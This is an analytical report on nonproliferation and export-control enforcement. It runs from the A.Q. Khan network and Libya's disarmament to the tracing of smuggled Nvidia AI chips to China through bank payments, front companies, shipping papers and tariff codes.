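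That is plausible, though Germany had stopped shipments in transit before the PSI existed. The initiative doesn't deserve credit for finding the cargo, because the search for Khan's network began years earlier. At most it shortened the talks with Germany and Italy, which mattered because the ship was already in the Mediterranean. According to Tobey, American officials had often tracked illicit shipments before 2003 and failed to stop them because the goods moved faster than the diplomacy. The United States later tried to reduce such delays through ship-boarding agreements, which speed up permission to stop and search suspect vessels. By June 2005 it had signed them with Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Croatia. Liberia and Panama have the most foreign vessels on their registers.

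### The argument over waiting

In his memoir, Tenet defended the years of watching. He wrote that the natural instinct on finding a shred of intelligence about nuclear proliferation is to act at once, but that an agency has to follow the links patiently so that it can remove the network "root and branch". If it takes off only the top, he argued, the network grows back. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official until August 2001, described the same debate to the Los Angeles Times. He said the government could have stopped the network "as we knew it" at any time, but the case for waiting prevailed. The phrase "as we knew it" is important because in 2000 the services did not yet know about the factory in Malaysia.

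The agencies also had sources to protect. A former intelligence officer told the newspaper that acting on a single intercept could have exposed an NSA collection system costing millions of dollars. Richard Falkenrath, who worked on the National Security Council staff in 2001, recalled a suspicion that "the intelligence guys were all about reporting and watching", as well as the question of what Pakistan would tolerate. The New York Times asked in 2004 whether Washington had moved slowly because it needed the help of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, against al-Qaeda.

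Critics point above all to the nuclear weapon design that Khan's network delivered to Libya in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after American and British intelligence had identified Libya as a suspected customer. The material Libya later handed over contained about 100 production drawings for a warhead that China had tested in 1966, along with hundreds of pages of notes and unclassified documents. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said he could not see what waiting had gained, since Iran had also obtained centrifuge equipment and possibly a weapon design. An American diplomat in Europe found it "absolutely shocking" that Khan had spread nuclear knowledge while under observation.

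Searching cargo ships would not have reliably turned up two bags of paper. To prevent the sale of the design, the Americans would have had to get Khan arrested or persuade Pakistan to confine him, and they may not have known the design was for sale. Wolf was unsure whether either government knew about it before Libya decided to disarm. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to leaving Khan free than to letting particular shipments through.

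Pakistan was unlikely to act against A.Q. Khan, a national hero, on a foreign government's word. In January 1999 the US deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to stop nuclear deals with North Korea. Sharif replied that nothing nuclear was taking place. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier (no relation to A.Q. Khan), later said that the American warnings had been vague and that Pakistan would have acted on real evidence.

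Tenet brought such evidence to Musharraf on 25 September 2003, about a week before the seizure, because he and Bush expected the seizure to alert Khan. In Musharraf's hotel suite in New York, Tenet laid out blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and named the countries that had bought them. Musharraf said he would take care of it. The US deputy secretary of state presented more evidence in Islamabad on 6 October. Even so, Khan did not confess on television until 4 February 2004, and he received a pardon immediately.

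This supports Tenet's argument that the Americans needed proof. How far that argument excuses the delay depends on when the CIA obtained the drawings. If the agency had them in 2001, it could have shown them to Musharraf before Libya received the weapon design, unless doing so would have exposed the person who stole them.

Tobey adds that the CIA tried to watch Khan so closely that he could do little harm. The network's deliveries suggest that this did not work. The boxes at Taranto came from SCOPE's fourth shipment to Dubai, and the first three had left the factory when British analysts already knew of production in Malaysia. By January 2004 Libya had some 500 tons of nuclear equipment from the network. Tenet himself said in *Remarks as prepared* (Tenet, 2004), a speech at Georgetown University, that Khan had been "shaving years off" the weapons programmes of several states.

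Waiting also became less useful once the network knew about the surveillance. Investigators told the Los Angeles Times that its members began shredding papers and deleting emails in the summer of 2002. Each further month of watching gave them more time to destroy records, some of which might have identified other customers. By January 2003 the British had concluded that it would be dangerous to let Khan's activities continue, but the seizure did not come for another nine months. Waiting is easy to defend for 2000, when the services had only fragments of intelligence, but much harder after the middle of 2002.

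The seizure did not stop the network either. Tahir arranged his next shipment to Libya two weeks later, perhaps because the Americans and British had kept the operation quiet.

### Why Libya gave up its weapons programmes

Wolf called the Khan case a "textbook case of government doing things right". Bush administration officials argued that patience had worked because the intelligence persuaded Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to disarm. That argument depends on why Gaddafi disarmed. The order of events in 2003, taken mostly from Tobey's account, rules out some of the simpler explanations.

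| Date in 2003 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Gaddafi's son Saif and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, offer Britain talks on Libya's weapons; the Iraq war begins on 20 March |
| April to August | Three meetings in Europe; Libya will not agree to verification |
| Early September | Gaddafi rejects inspections but says experts might make "visits" |
| 3 or 4 October | The BBC China reaches Taranto |
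| 7 October | A British intelligence officer tells the Libyans about the seizure |
| 19–29 October | American and British experts make a first visit and receive incomplete answers |
| 1–12 December | On a second visit, Libya admits to a nuclear weapons programme and to having the weapon design |
| 13 December | American forces capture Saddam Hussein |
| 19 December | Libya publicly renounces its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes |

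Some officials credited the threat of force. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said Gaddafi decided to "come clean" once Bush had made clear to him how dangerous his position was, according to The Washington Times (2004). Libya did make its approach as the Iraq war was starting. Kappes thought the quick defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan had deeply impressed the Libyans, and Robert Joseph, the White House official who negotiated the final statement in London, sensed that Saddam's capture weighed on them. But Libya had admitted to its nuclear weapons programme by 12 December, the day before Saddam was captured, so his capture can explain only the last step, the public announcement. Fear of invasion also does not explain why Libya kept refusing inspections for months after Baghdad fell in April.

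Sanctions relief has a longer history. Martin Indyk, who led the American side in secret talks with Libya in 1999, later wrote that the Libyans had offered at the first meeting to end their weapons programmes. The Americans gave priority to the bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay $2.7 billion in compensation for the bombing, which cleared the way for ending United Nations sanctions but left American ones in place. Libya's oil industry had been built on American equipment and badly needed parts and investment. In London on 16 December, the Libyan negotiators tried to begin with the lifting of sanctions. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that some observers saw Libya's decision as part of a long diplomatic effort to escape isolation.

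*Case Study*, the US commission's review, reports that before 2003 American political analysts thought renouncing the weapons would be a natural next step for Gaddafi, but could not firmly predict it while Libya was still buying components. The purchases are also the main difficulty with the view that sanctions led him to renounce the weapons. Libya ordered its 10,000 centrifuges after the 1999 offer and kept receiving parts while it negotiated over Lockerbie. Gaddafi evidently hoped to have both the trade and the weapons programme.

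Before the seizure, the Libyans had not agreed a date for the experts' visit. Four days after the ship reached Taranto, the British officer presented them with evidence of an active enrichment programme, and the experts were in Libya within another two weeks. The Libyans said that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. The commission called the seizure a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes. Saif Gaddafi later said that the discreet handling of the affair had convinced his father that the Americans did not intend to humiliate him.

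But Libya had opened the talks six months before the seizure, and in April Musa Kusa had conceded that Libya had broken nearly every arms control treaty it had signed. The seizure also did not produce a full confession. The October visitors left knowing that they had not heard everything, and Kappes and his British counterpart had to confront the Libyans with more evidence in late November. According to Tenet, the Libyans showed the weapon design only once they were convinced that the CIA knew the programme was for weapons.

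Libya may also have given up something it could not use. The commission lists slow technical progress as one possible reason for the decision, and RUSI notes that much of Khan's equipment had barely left its packing crates.

The seizure therefore probably affected how much Libya disclosed more than whether it wanted a deal. Sanctions and isolation explain why Gaddafi was negotiating, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq probably made delay look riskier to him. Without the seized containers, he could have tried to trade away his chemical weapons and some old equipment while keeping the centrifuges hidden. Intercepting the BBC China thus achieved far more than stopping its cargo, but that only partly justifies the long wait. The services had started watching years before Libya asked for talks, and they could not have planned to seize a ship in the middle of a negotiation.

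### The same choice with AI chips

Investigators who suspect the Malaysian front company in the Chengdu example face a similar decision. The manufacturer in Taiwan could refuse the order, or officials could ask for a hold on the crates in Kuala Lumpur, and either would keep all 512 chips out of Chengdu that day. But refusing the order would leave investigators with little more than an odd website, a rented office and a suspicious form. If they let it proceed, they could record the payment from Singapore, the relabelling and the waybill to Hong Kong. Together these would be good evidence that the buyer had lied, and they might reveal who was paying. But by the time investigators had all this evidence, the servers could be in China, where no American or Malaysian court could recover them.

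Criminal investigators often begin after the goods have gone. On 27 February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation in a case involving servers. Reporters asked the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, whether any of the chips had reached China, particularly the AI company DeepSeek. He answered that the authorities knew at that point that the servers had gone to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025). Prosecutors can bring this charge before they know where the goods ended up, because it depends on what the accused told somebody, but the charge does not recover the goods.

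How long to wait depends partly on how soon the buyer can use a delivery. A centrifuge casing is useless until the other hundred or so components arrive and somebody can assemble them, which gave the services watching Libya some room for error. A server can be in use within days of arrival. On the other hand, 512 chips add very little to China's total, while a single weapon design can save a nuclear programme years. It may be reasonable to let a small chip order through to identify a large buyer, but rarely a shipment of many thousands.

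Tenet's root-and-branch argument is also weaker for chips. Khan's suppliers had built up skills and contacts over decades, and their customers could not easily replace them. But an agent diverting chips who loses a front company in Kuala Lumpur can register another within weeks. Watching for months makes more sense when it might expose someone harder to replace, such as a server manufacturer's employee who knowingly approves false orders, or a financier behind several front companies.

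Investigators also have to consider what a stop would reveal. A seller can turn down an order over missing documents or poor credit, and the buyer may never learn that anyone was watching. An arrest or a seizure is much more conspicuous, but a seizure can also protect a source, because investigators can then show people the goods. RUSI makes this point about Taranto, where the containers let the Americans and British demonstrate what they knew without revealing all the ways they had learned it. A routine customs inspection could do the same in a chip case if it turned up servers in crates labelled as ordinary computer parts.

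A company can refuse a sale on suspicion alone, whereas a prosecutor usually has to prove that particular people knew the end-user statement was false. An early refusal is usually better for limiting China's computing power, even if nobody goes to prison. It may be worth letting one more consignment move under observation if the aim is to close a route that has already carried several large orders, provided that a cooperative government can still stop it before it reaches Hong Kong. Investigators who choose to wait should agree beforehand on the port or the quantity at which they will step in. In the Khan case, the British judged in January 2003 that the danger had become too great, but SCOPE was still shipping parts to Dubai that August.

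## Tracing payments behind front companies

While American and British intelligence services followed centrifuge parts out of Malaysia, they also collected details of the banks that Khan's traders used. Proliferation finance means the payments, credit and banking services used in illicit purchases for weapons programmes. AI chip smugglers pay for their goods in much the same way, whether or not the final customer has anything to do with weapons. A front company usually has little money of its own, so somebody has to send it the money for the goods, and banks keep records of those transfers.

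### From the buyer's bank to the supplier's

Suppose the 64 servers in the Chengdu example cost $30 million. The developer pays the trading firm in Singapore, which pays the front company in Kuala Lumpur, which pays the manufacturer in Taiwan. All three payments are in dollars, because that is how server makers usually price their products.

The bank in Kuala Lumpur and the manufacturer's bank in Taiwan both keep dollar accounts at the same large bank in New York. A bank that holds accounts for other banks is called a correspondent bank. When the Malaysian bank instructs it to, the New York bank moves $30 million from the Malaysian bank's account to the Taiwanese bank's. If the two banks use different correspondents, the money moves between those correspondents through an American payment system.

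| Bank | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's bank, Chengdu | The developer paid a Singapore trading firm, perhaps for "equipment" | The front company and the manufacturer |
| Trading firm's bank, Singapore | Money came from Chengdu and left for Kuala Lumpur | What the front company bought |
| Front company's bank, Kuala Lumpur | A new customer received money from Singapore and paid a server manufacturer | The developer |
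| Correspondent bank, New York | For each payment it handles: payer, payee, their banks, the amount and any stated purpose | Contracts, shipping papers and payments through other correspondents |
| Manufacturer's bank, Taiwan | A Malaysian company paid for servers | Where that company got the money |

The Singapore bank comes closest to seeing the connection, but trading firms routinely receive money from one country and send it to another. The New York bank might handle all three payments but would still have to match them. The trading firm can make that difficult by splitting the sum or mixing it with other customers' money.

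Dollar payments matter to US authorities because they leave records in the United States even when the buyer, the seller and the goods never enter the country. Investigators can demand those records from the correspondent bank, prosecutors can charge a foreigner with misusing the US financial system, and courts can order the seizure of money in the account. Some payments, however, may leave no US record. Some dollar payments within Hong Kong settle locally, a payment between two customers of the same bank may not need a correspondent, and a renminbi payment normally leaves no trace in New York. The developer could pay its agent in renminbi and leave only the last payment, from Malaysia to Taiwan, in dollars.

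### What banks learn about the goods

A payment message may contain nothing about the goods beyond an invoice number. Banks learn more when they finance the trade. Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents documents, typically an invoice, a packing list and a transport document. The bank checks these documents against the terms of the credit but does not inspect the goods. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, has warned that banks do not necessarily verify the documents either, according to Global Trade Review's *Money laundering groups ‘exploiting trade finance transactions’, task force warns*.

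Most trade involves even less paperwork. In open-account trade, the seller ships the goods and the buyer pays the invoice later by ordinary transfer, so the banks learn almost nothing about what the payment is for. Global Financial Integrity (2022) lists this among the features that make trade attractive to people evading sanctions. A supplier that doesn't know the buyer may ask for payment in advance instead, but the bank learns no more that way.

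Even accurate descriptions of the goods would be of limited help, because many are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. FATF found that identifying the dangerous ones takes specialist knowledge even when the details are available. ICC's *How Does Global Trade and Receivables Finance Mitigate against Proliferation Financing?* therefore recommends looking at context, such as the quantity and the other party to the deal. Malaysian nuclear experts could not identify SCOPE's parts from photographs, so a bank clerk could hardly have identified them from the words "aluminium casings" on an invoice.

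A bank that finds a payment suspicious files a suspicious-activity report, which in the United States goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. US banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, normally within 30 days of noticing them, and must not tell the customer. They don't need proof of a crime. The report names the people and accounts involved and explains what looked wrong. Investigators can search for it years later when one of the names turns up in another case.

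### Cash and bank transfers in the Khan network

Little about the Khan network's payments is public, and some of the known payments would never have passed through a bank. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Iran paid about $3 million in cash for two containers of used centrifuge parts in the mid-1990s. The money, in UAE dirhams, came in two briefcases and went to an apartment where Khan stayed when he visited Dubai.

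The Libyan order was too large and involved too many ordinary companies to be paid for entirely in cash. SCOPE presumably received its 13 million ringgit by bank transfer, and its bank would have seen a Dubai trading company paying an engineering firm for machined parts. Libya paid the network in separate transactions. American officials valued the BBC China's cargo at many times the price of SCOPE's whole contract, but only someone who could see both what Libya paid and what SCOPE received would have noticed the gap.

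Banks were not looking for such payments at the time. RUSI's *Countering Proliferation Finance* (2016) notes that most countries had procedures to stop the goods for illicit weapons programmes but none to stop the money. ASIS International's *Banking Against Proliferation* (2008) still described the financial industry as a wide-open loophole five years after the seizure at Taranto.

In June 2008 FATF published a set of typologies, which are descriptions of methods drawn from real cases. It distinguished people who knowingly help a weapons programme from the manufacturers, shippers and banks that do so unwittingly. It also gave banks a list of indicators, including a customer whose activity does not match its stated business, a freight forwarder named as the final destination of the goods, and payment from somebody who does not appear in the trade documents. FATF's *Combating Proliferation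 Financing* (2010) records that a project team then worked on what governments should do with these findings.

The binding standard that followed in 2012 is narrower than the typologies. It requires countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has listed over weapons programmes. Only 16 per cent of the countries FATF has assessed do this with high or substantial effectiveness, according to VinciWorks' *FATF seeks a stronger global response to proliferation financing and sanctions*. Even full compliance would not stop payments for smuggled AI chips, because the Security Council has listed no chip smugglers and China could veto any proposal to add them. A bank in Singapore that passes on the Chengdu developer's money therefore breaks no UN sanction.

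### Li Fangwei's front companies

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, owned a graphite and metals factory in Dalian, in north-eastern China, and sold materials to Iran's missile programme. The US Treasury sanctioned his main company, LIMMT, in 2006, so American banks had to block any payment that named it. Li kept trading through companies with other names.

Li's customers and suppliers still used dollars, so his front companies' payments passed through correspondent accounts in the United States. Investigators could start from a front company they had connected with Li and see who else had paid it or received money from it. The work was slow. Iran Watch's *Combating Illicit Financing by Anonymous Shell Companies (Excerpts)* reports that the shell companies created numerous hurdles for the FBI, and that some of the American firms Li tried to deal with did not know who owned the other company.

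Li's own money was in China, where a US court order had no force. In December 2013 and April 2014, US authorities obtained warrants to seize about $6.9 million from US accounts held by the foreign banks his companies used. The US Department of Justice described this money as a substitute for what the front companies held at banks in China. The foreign banks bore the immediate loss, which gave them a reason to examine customers like Li more closely.

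It did not put his associates out of business. In 2023 a New York grand jury charged Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of a Dalian graphite company called Sinotech, with using the US financial system between 2019 and 2022 for the benefit of a purported Iranian entity. The indictment, *United States of America v. Xiangjiang Qiao* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023), concerns much the same trade from the same city.

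Front companies can move large sums through New York unnoticed. In 2016 prosecutors accused four people at a trading company in the Chinese border city of Dandong of making dollar payments for a sanctioned North Korean bank. Front companies kept the bank's name out of the payments, and the American correspondent banks did not detect its involvement, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted*. Prosecutors did not accuse the correspondents of wrongdoing. In another North Korean case, eight international banks allegedly processed more than $700 million in prohibited transactions, according to JD Supra's *Indictment Again Highlights the Role of Correspondent Banking in Money Laundering*. The banks had the records, but checking names against a sanctions list does not catch a company that isn't on it.

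### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor was a company in Tampa, Florida, that never handled a property deal. In November 2025 prosecutors charged its two owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, with using it to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China without a licence. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, who was in Tampa on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama. The details that follow are allegations from the indictment.

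Ho, Li and Chen found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and a second American company. According to Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, Raymond, whose company was licensed to sell Nvidia products, supplied some of the chips. The group then sent the chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand with false papers and invented contracts.

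Two shipments totaling 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has slightly less than a third of the H100's rated computing power, so the 400 chips amount to about 125 H100e. Law enforcement stopped two other exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (US Department of Justice, 2025) states that the conspirators received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. That comes to about $9,700 a chip if it paid only for the A100s, but some of it may have been for the orders that failed. Ho faced nine counts of money laundering and Raymond seven, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for smuggling. US law treats sending money into the country to promote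 smuggling as laundering, even if the sender earned it honestly. Prosecutors can therefore charge a wire transfer as a crime as well as use it as evidence of who paid.

### Hao Global

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global near Houston in November 2014 and did nothing with it for almost ten years. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Its business address was a vacant office suite. The US attorney in Houston said the company had "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025.

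More than $50 million reached Hao Global from China. The Wire China, which gives the fullest account of the court papers, reports that two Chinese companies paid through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. The supplier was the American arm of the computer maker Lenovo, in North Carolina. The court papers contain no suggestion that Lenovo took part. Lenovo said Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances in what looked like a standard domestic sale.

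The first order, worth $10.8 million, was for 60 baseboards, each a circuit board with eight H100s. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Hsu flew to North Carolina on 12 November 2024 to inspect the goods and described them in the shipping papers as computer servers. The baseboards left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong.

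The records show that a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million for the second order on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu passed the same sum on to Lenovo as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the first part of the order in Atlanta on 24 February.

Fortune Global was itself probably a front. Its registered owner was Wang Lei, but its website was set up with an email address at Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics firm, and a supplier described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Investigators traced the payment only as far as Hong Kong and needed other records to connect the company to Shenzhen.

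After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu turned to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT company in the city, of directing workers there to cover Nvidia's labels with ones reading SANDKYAN, a made-up brand. BIS investigators found five such shipments, which the smugglers declared as "adapters" and sent to Canada, probably on their way to China. In early May 2025, somebody told agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent watched the relabelling on 12 May, and agents removed more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

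The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips. On 20 May a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly sent a team to inspect the chips on 27 May, and an associate then wired the ransom to a government-controlled account. Trucks came for the chips the next day, and agents detained the shipment again. Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty.

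The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* alleges that each of the two men conspired with employees of the Hong Kong logistics company. Fortune Global's payment to Hsu therefore shows who funded one order and also links his purchases in Texas to the warehouses in New Jersey.

Payments also give a more accurate figure than the headline $160.8 million, which is the total of Hsu's orders. He paid Lenovo only $53 million, enough for roughly 2,300 chips at the average price of about $22,900. Investigators estimated that about $50 million worth, or some 2,200 H100e, reached China. That would be nearly everything Hsu paid for, although agents stopped at least one of his shipments. Either most of the equipment they seized in New Jersey came from other buyers, as some of the pallets did, or the estimate is too high.

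### Whether the money came first

The public record does not show that a bank report started any of these investigations. Intercepts and informants led to Khan. Li was on a sanctions list before investigators traced his front companies. A tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse, and neither the reason for the Atlanta stop nor the origin of the Janford case is public. Tracing payments was most useful once investigators had a name, because it could then reveal who was behind the name and what else that person was buying.

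The record is biased against showing cases that began with bank reports, though. US law forbids banks and officials to reveal that a suspicious-activity report exists, so prosecutors who began with one would obtain the underlying bank records and cite those instead. Some of the cases whose origins are unexplained may well have started this way. FinCEN publishes statistics on the reports, but Abdelhady notes in *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions* that it is unclear how those statistics classify suspicions about exports.

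A report could have helped with Hao Global's second order. Hsu forwarded the deposit within two days, so a bank that took the full 30 days to file would have been too late to stop the money. But the goods reached Atlanta more than five weeks after he paid Lenovo, which would have left agents about a week to act.

### Signs a bank could have noticed

Janford and Hao Global were both American companies. Hao Global banked in the United States, and Janford may have too. A US bank that held their accounts was better placed than a correspondent bank in New York to notice the signs below, because it could see the whole account and had a duty to understand the customer's business. Each sign also occurs at honest companies.

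| Sign | Where it appeared | Honest customers who would show it too |
|---|---|---|
| Business unrelated to the purchases | Janford, in name a property firm | Companies that changed trade and kept the name |
| A dormant company suddenly handles millions | Hao Global | New data-centre firms, and companies set up to own a single project |
| Money leaves in the same amount soon after it arrives | Hao Global's $1.5 million | Dealers passing on a customer's deposit |
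| Payments through several countries | Hao Global | Resellers with foreign clients, and groups that pay all their bills from Singapore |
| A logistics company pays for the goods | Fortune Global | Forwarders that also act as purchasing agents |
| Hardly any spending on wages or rent | Probably Hao Global, given the vacant office | One-person brokers and holding companies |

A mismatch between the business and the purchase is the strongest of these. The US attorney in Tampa asked why a realty company was sending chips to Malaysia and Thailand, according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. It is also the easiest to avoid, because a technology company that buys servers would not surprise its bank. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers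 to China, nearly twice the value of Hsu's orders. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

Even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when smuggling is rare. Suppose a group of banks handles 10,000 large payments for servers in a year, and ten of them are for diverted chips. A sign that appears in eight of those ten and in only 2 per cent of the honest payments would flag eight diverted payments and about 200 honest ones. Requiring a second sign, found in three-quarters of the diverted payments and 5 per cent of the honest ones, would leave six diverted and ten honest payments if the two signs were unrelated, few enough for an investigator to check. But the signs are often related. A new data-centre company is likely to have no trading history, few staff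 and foreign investors all at once, even if it is honest, and the AI boom has produced many such companies.

The best evidence against Hsu was a contradiction between records held by two companies. His bank knew that his money came from Asia, and Lenovo knew that he had named an American user for the first order. Foreign money for an American data centre does not prove wrongdoing, but it would have justified asking who the user was. Someone had to compare the bank's records with the end-user statement to see the contradiction. Investigators can do this once they suspect a company, but banks and suppliers rarely see each other's files.

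Better company registers would have helped less, because Hsu openly owned Hao Global, and Ho and Li openly owned Janford. They concealed who their customers were.

### Official guidance to banks

In 2022, FinCEN and BIS began jointly warning banks about Russia-related evasion of export controls. In one alert, they listed 22 red flags and noted that an exporter's bank or a correspondent bank may see the importer's payment for the goods, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*. They extended the warnings to evasion worldwide in November 2023, as Global Relay's *New guidance on evasion of US export controls urges focus on Russia* describes. They also gave banks a key term to include when reporting suspected evasion, so that investigators could find the reports.

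The guidance specific to AI chips went to companies other than banks. On 13 May 2025 BIS published red flags for the diversion of advanced chips through third countries, which WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025) describes as help for companies checking their deals. Some of the red flags concern data centres and firms that rent out computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. FinCEN's *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* listed no alert to banks on AI chips up to September 2025. FinCEN issued an alert about front companies in May 2026, but it concerned Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Ballard Spahr's *FinCEN Alert AML Compliance Implications of IRGC Sanctions Evasion and Illicit Finance*.

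Banks nevertheless have a legal reason to pay attention. According to Crowell & Moring's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations*, BIS has told banks that if they cannot resolve red flags about a customer, it may be more likely to conclude that they knew of a violation in that customer's later transactions. A cautious bank might close the accounts of small server dealers, including honest ones, and some of those dealers would then move to banks that ask fewer questions.

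## Tracing goods through shipping papers and trade statistics

Bank records rarely show what the money bought or where the goods went next, so investigators look for that in shipping papers. Customs offices also publish totals from the declarations they receive, and analysts can search these for flows that no single case would reveal.

### The papers for one consignment

Suppose the manufacturer in Taiwan is sending the 64 servers to the front company in Kuala Lumpur. It writes an invoice with the price and the buyer's name, and a packing list with the number and weight of the crates. The airline issues an air waybill, which is both a receipt and a contract for carriage. If the servers went by sea, the shipping line would issue a bill of lading, which is also a receipt and a contract but can serve as proof of ownership too. The exporter files a declaration with customs in Taiwan, and the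 importer files another in Malaysia. Both declarations contain a tariff code, a number that classifies the goods so that customs can charge duty and compile statistics.

| Record | Main contents | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice and packing list | Seller, buyer, goods, price, number and weight of crates | Seller, buyer, forwarder; a bank if it finances the sale |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Shipper, recipient, route, weight, a short description | Carrier and forwarder |
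| Export declaration | Exporter, destination, tariff code, value, quantity | Customs in the country the goods leave |
| Import declaration | Importer, country of origin, tariff code, value, quantity | Customs in the country the goods enter |
| List of serial numbers | Each individual machine | Manufacturer, sometimes the distributor |

A US import entry contains a ten-digit tariff code, the country of origin, the port of entry, the value and the quantity, according to AI Analytics. An analyst cannot tell from these details which chip was shipped.

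The forwarder's new papers in Kuala Lumpur include a second waybill that names a different shipper. The airline may not even learn that name, because forwarders often combine several customers' cargo under one master waybill and list themselves as the shipper. Khan's traders did much the same in Dubai before loading the BBC China. Replacing shipping papers is also common outside the chip trade. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) lists re-invoicing, relabelling and new export documents among the services that intermediate countries provide for goods routed to avoid American tariffs.

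To connect the two sets of papers, an investigator needs the forwarder's files or a detail that the forwarder could not easily change, such as weight. A server with eight B200s weighs about 140 kilograms, so the consignment weighs about nine tonnes however the forwarder describes it. At $30 million, it would be worth more than $3,000 a kilogram, far more than cables or computer cases, but a smuggler can hide that by declaring a lower value.

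Malaysian customs officers have caught falsely described shipments by opening the crates. In June 2026 they found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as "computer components", in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Goods can wait or change planes in this zone without formally entering the country. On 15 October officers found another 30 servers there, declared as electric components. Customs linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

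The October servers were worth about $407,000 each. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) values the June consignment at about $13 million, or $180,000 a server. The syndicate may have moved to newer machines, or one of the valuations may be wrong. Either way, the number of servers alone is not enough to work out the number of chips.

Serial numbers are more useful after relabelling, because the manufacturer knows where it first sent each machine. Documents filed in China list a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai. A separate record lists another Blackwell server at the same facility and names the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. The company says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to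 Malaysia Under an Export License*. The Chinese filings and Gigabyte's account together point investigators to Malaysia, but neither identifies who moved the equipment to Shanghai.

### Many machines under one tariff code

The first six digits of a tariff code mean the same thing in nearly every country, and each country adds further digits of its own. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) puts GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia makes, under the ten-digit code 8473.30.1180. It uses only the first six digits to compare countries because some don't report the longer code, but 8473.30 covers computer parts of every kind. Complete servers often fall under 8471.50, which covers both a $2,000 office machine and a $400,000 AI server.

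When the US government put a tariff on the most advanced AI chips, it named three customs codes (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30) and added performance thresholds, according to the legal website Consilium Law. The thresholds were needed because the codes alone would have covered ordinary computers too.

A single order can mix controlled and uncontrolled machines. The US Department of Justice alleges that in October 2023 a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers from a Californian manufacturer for about $170 million. Only 600 contained a chip that needed an export licence.

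Published accounts of the same trade can therefore describe the goods differently. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* describes what appear to be the same exports, almost $2 billion in March, as graphics-processing units. The rise was too steep for office computers to explain, and most of it was probably AI hardware. But Malaysia was building data centres quickly at the time, so the rise does not show that anyone sent the machines on to China.

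### The Malaysia gap

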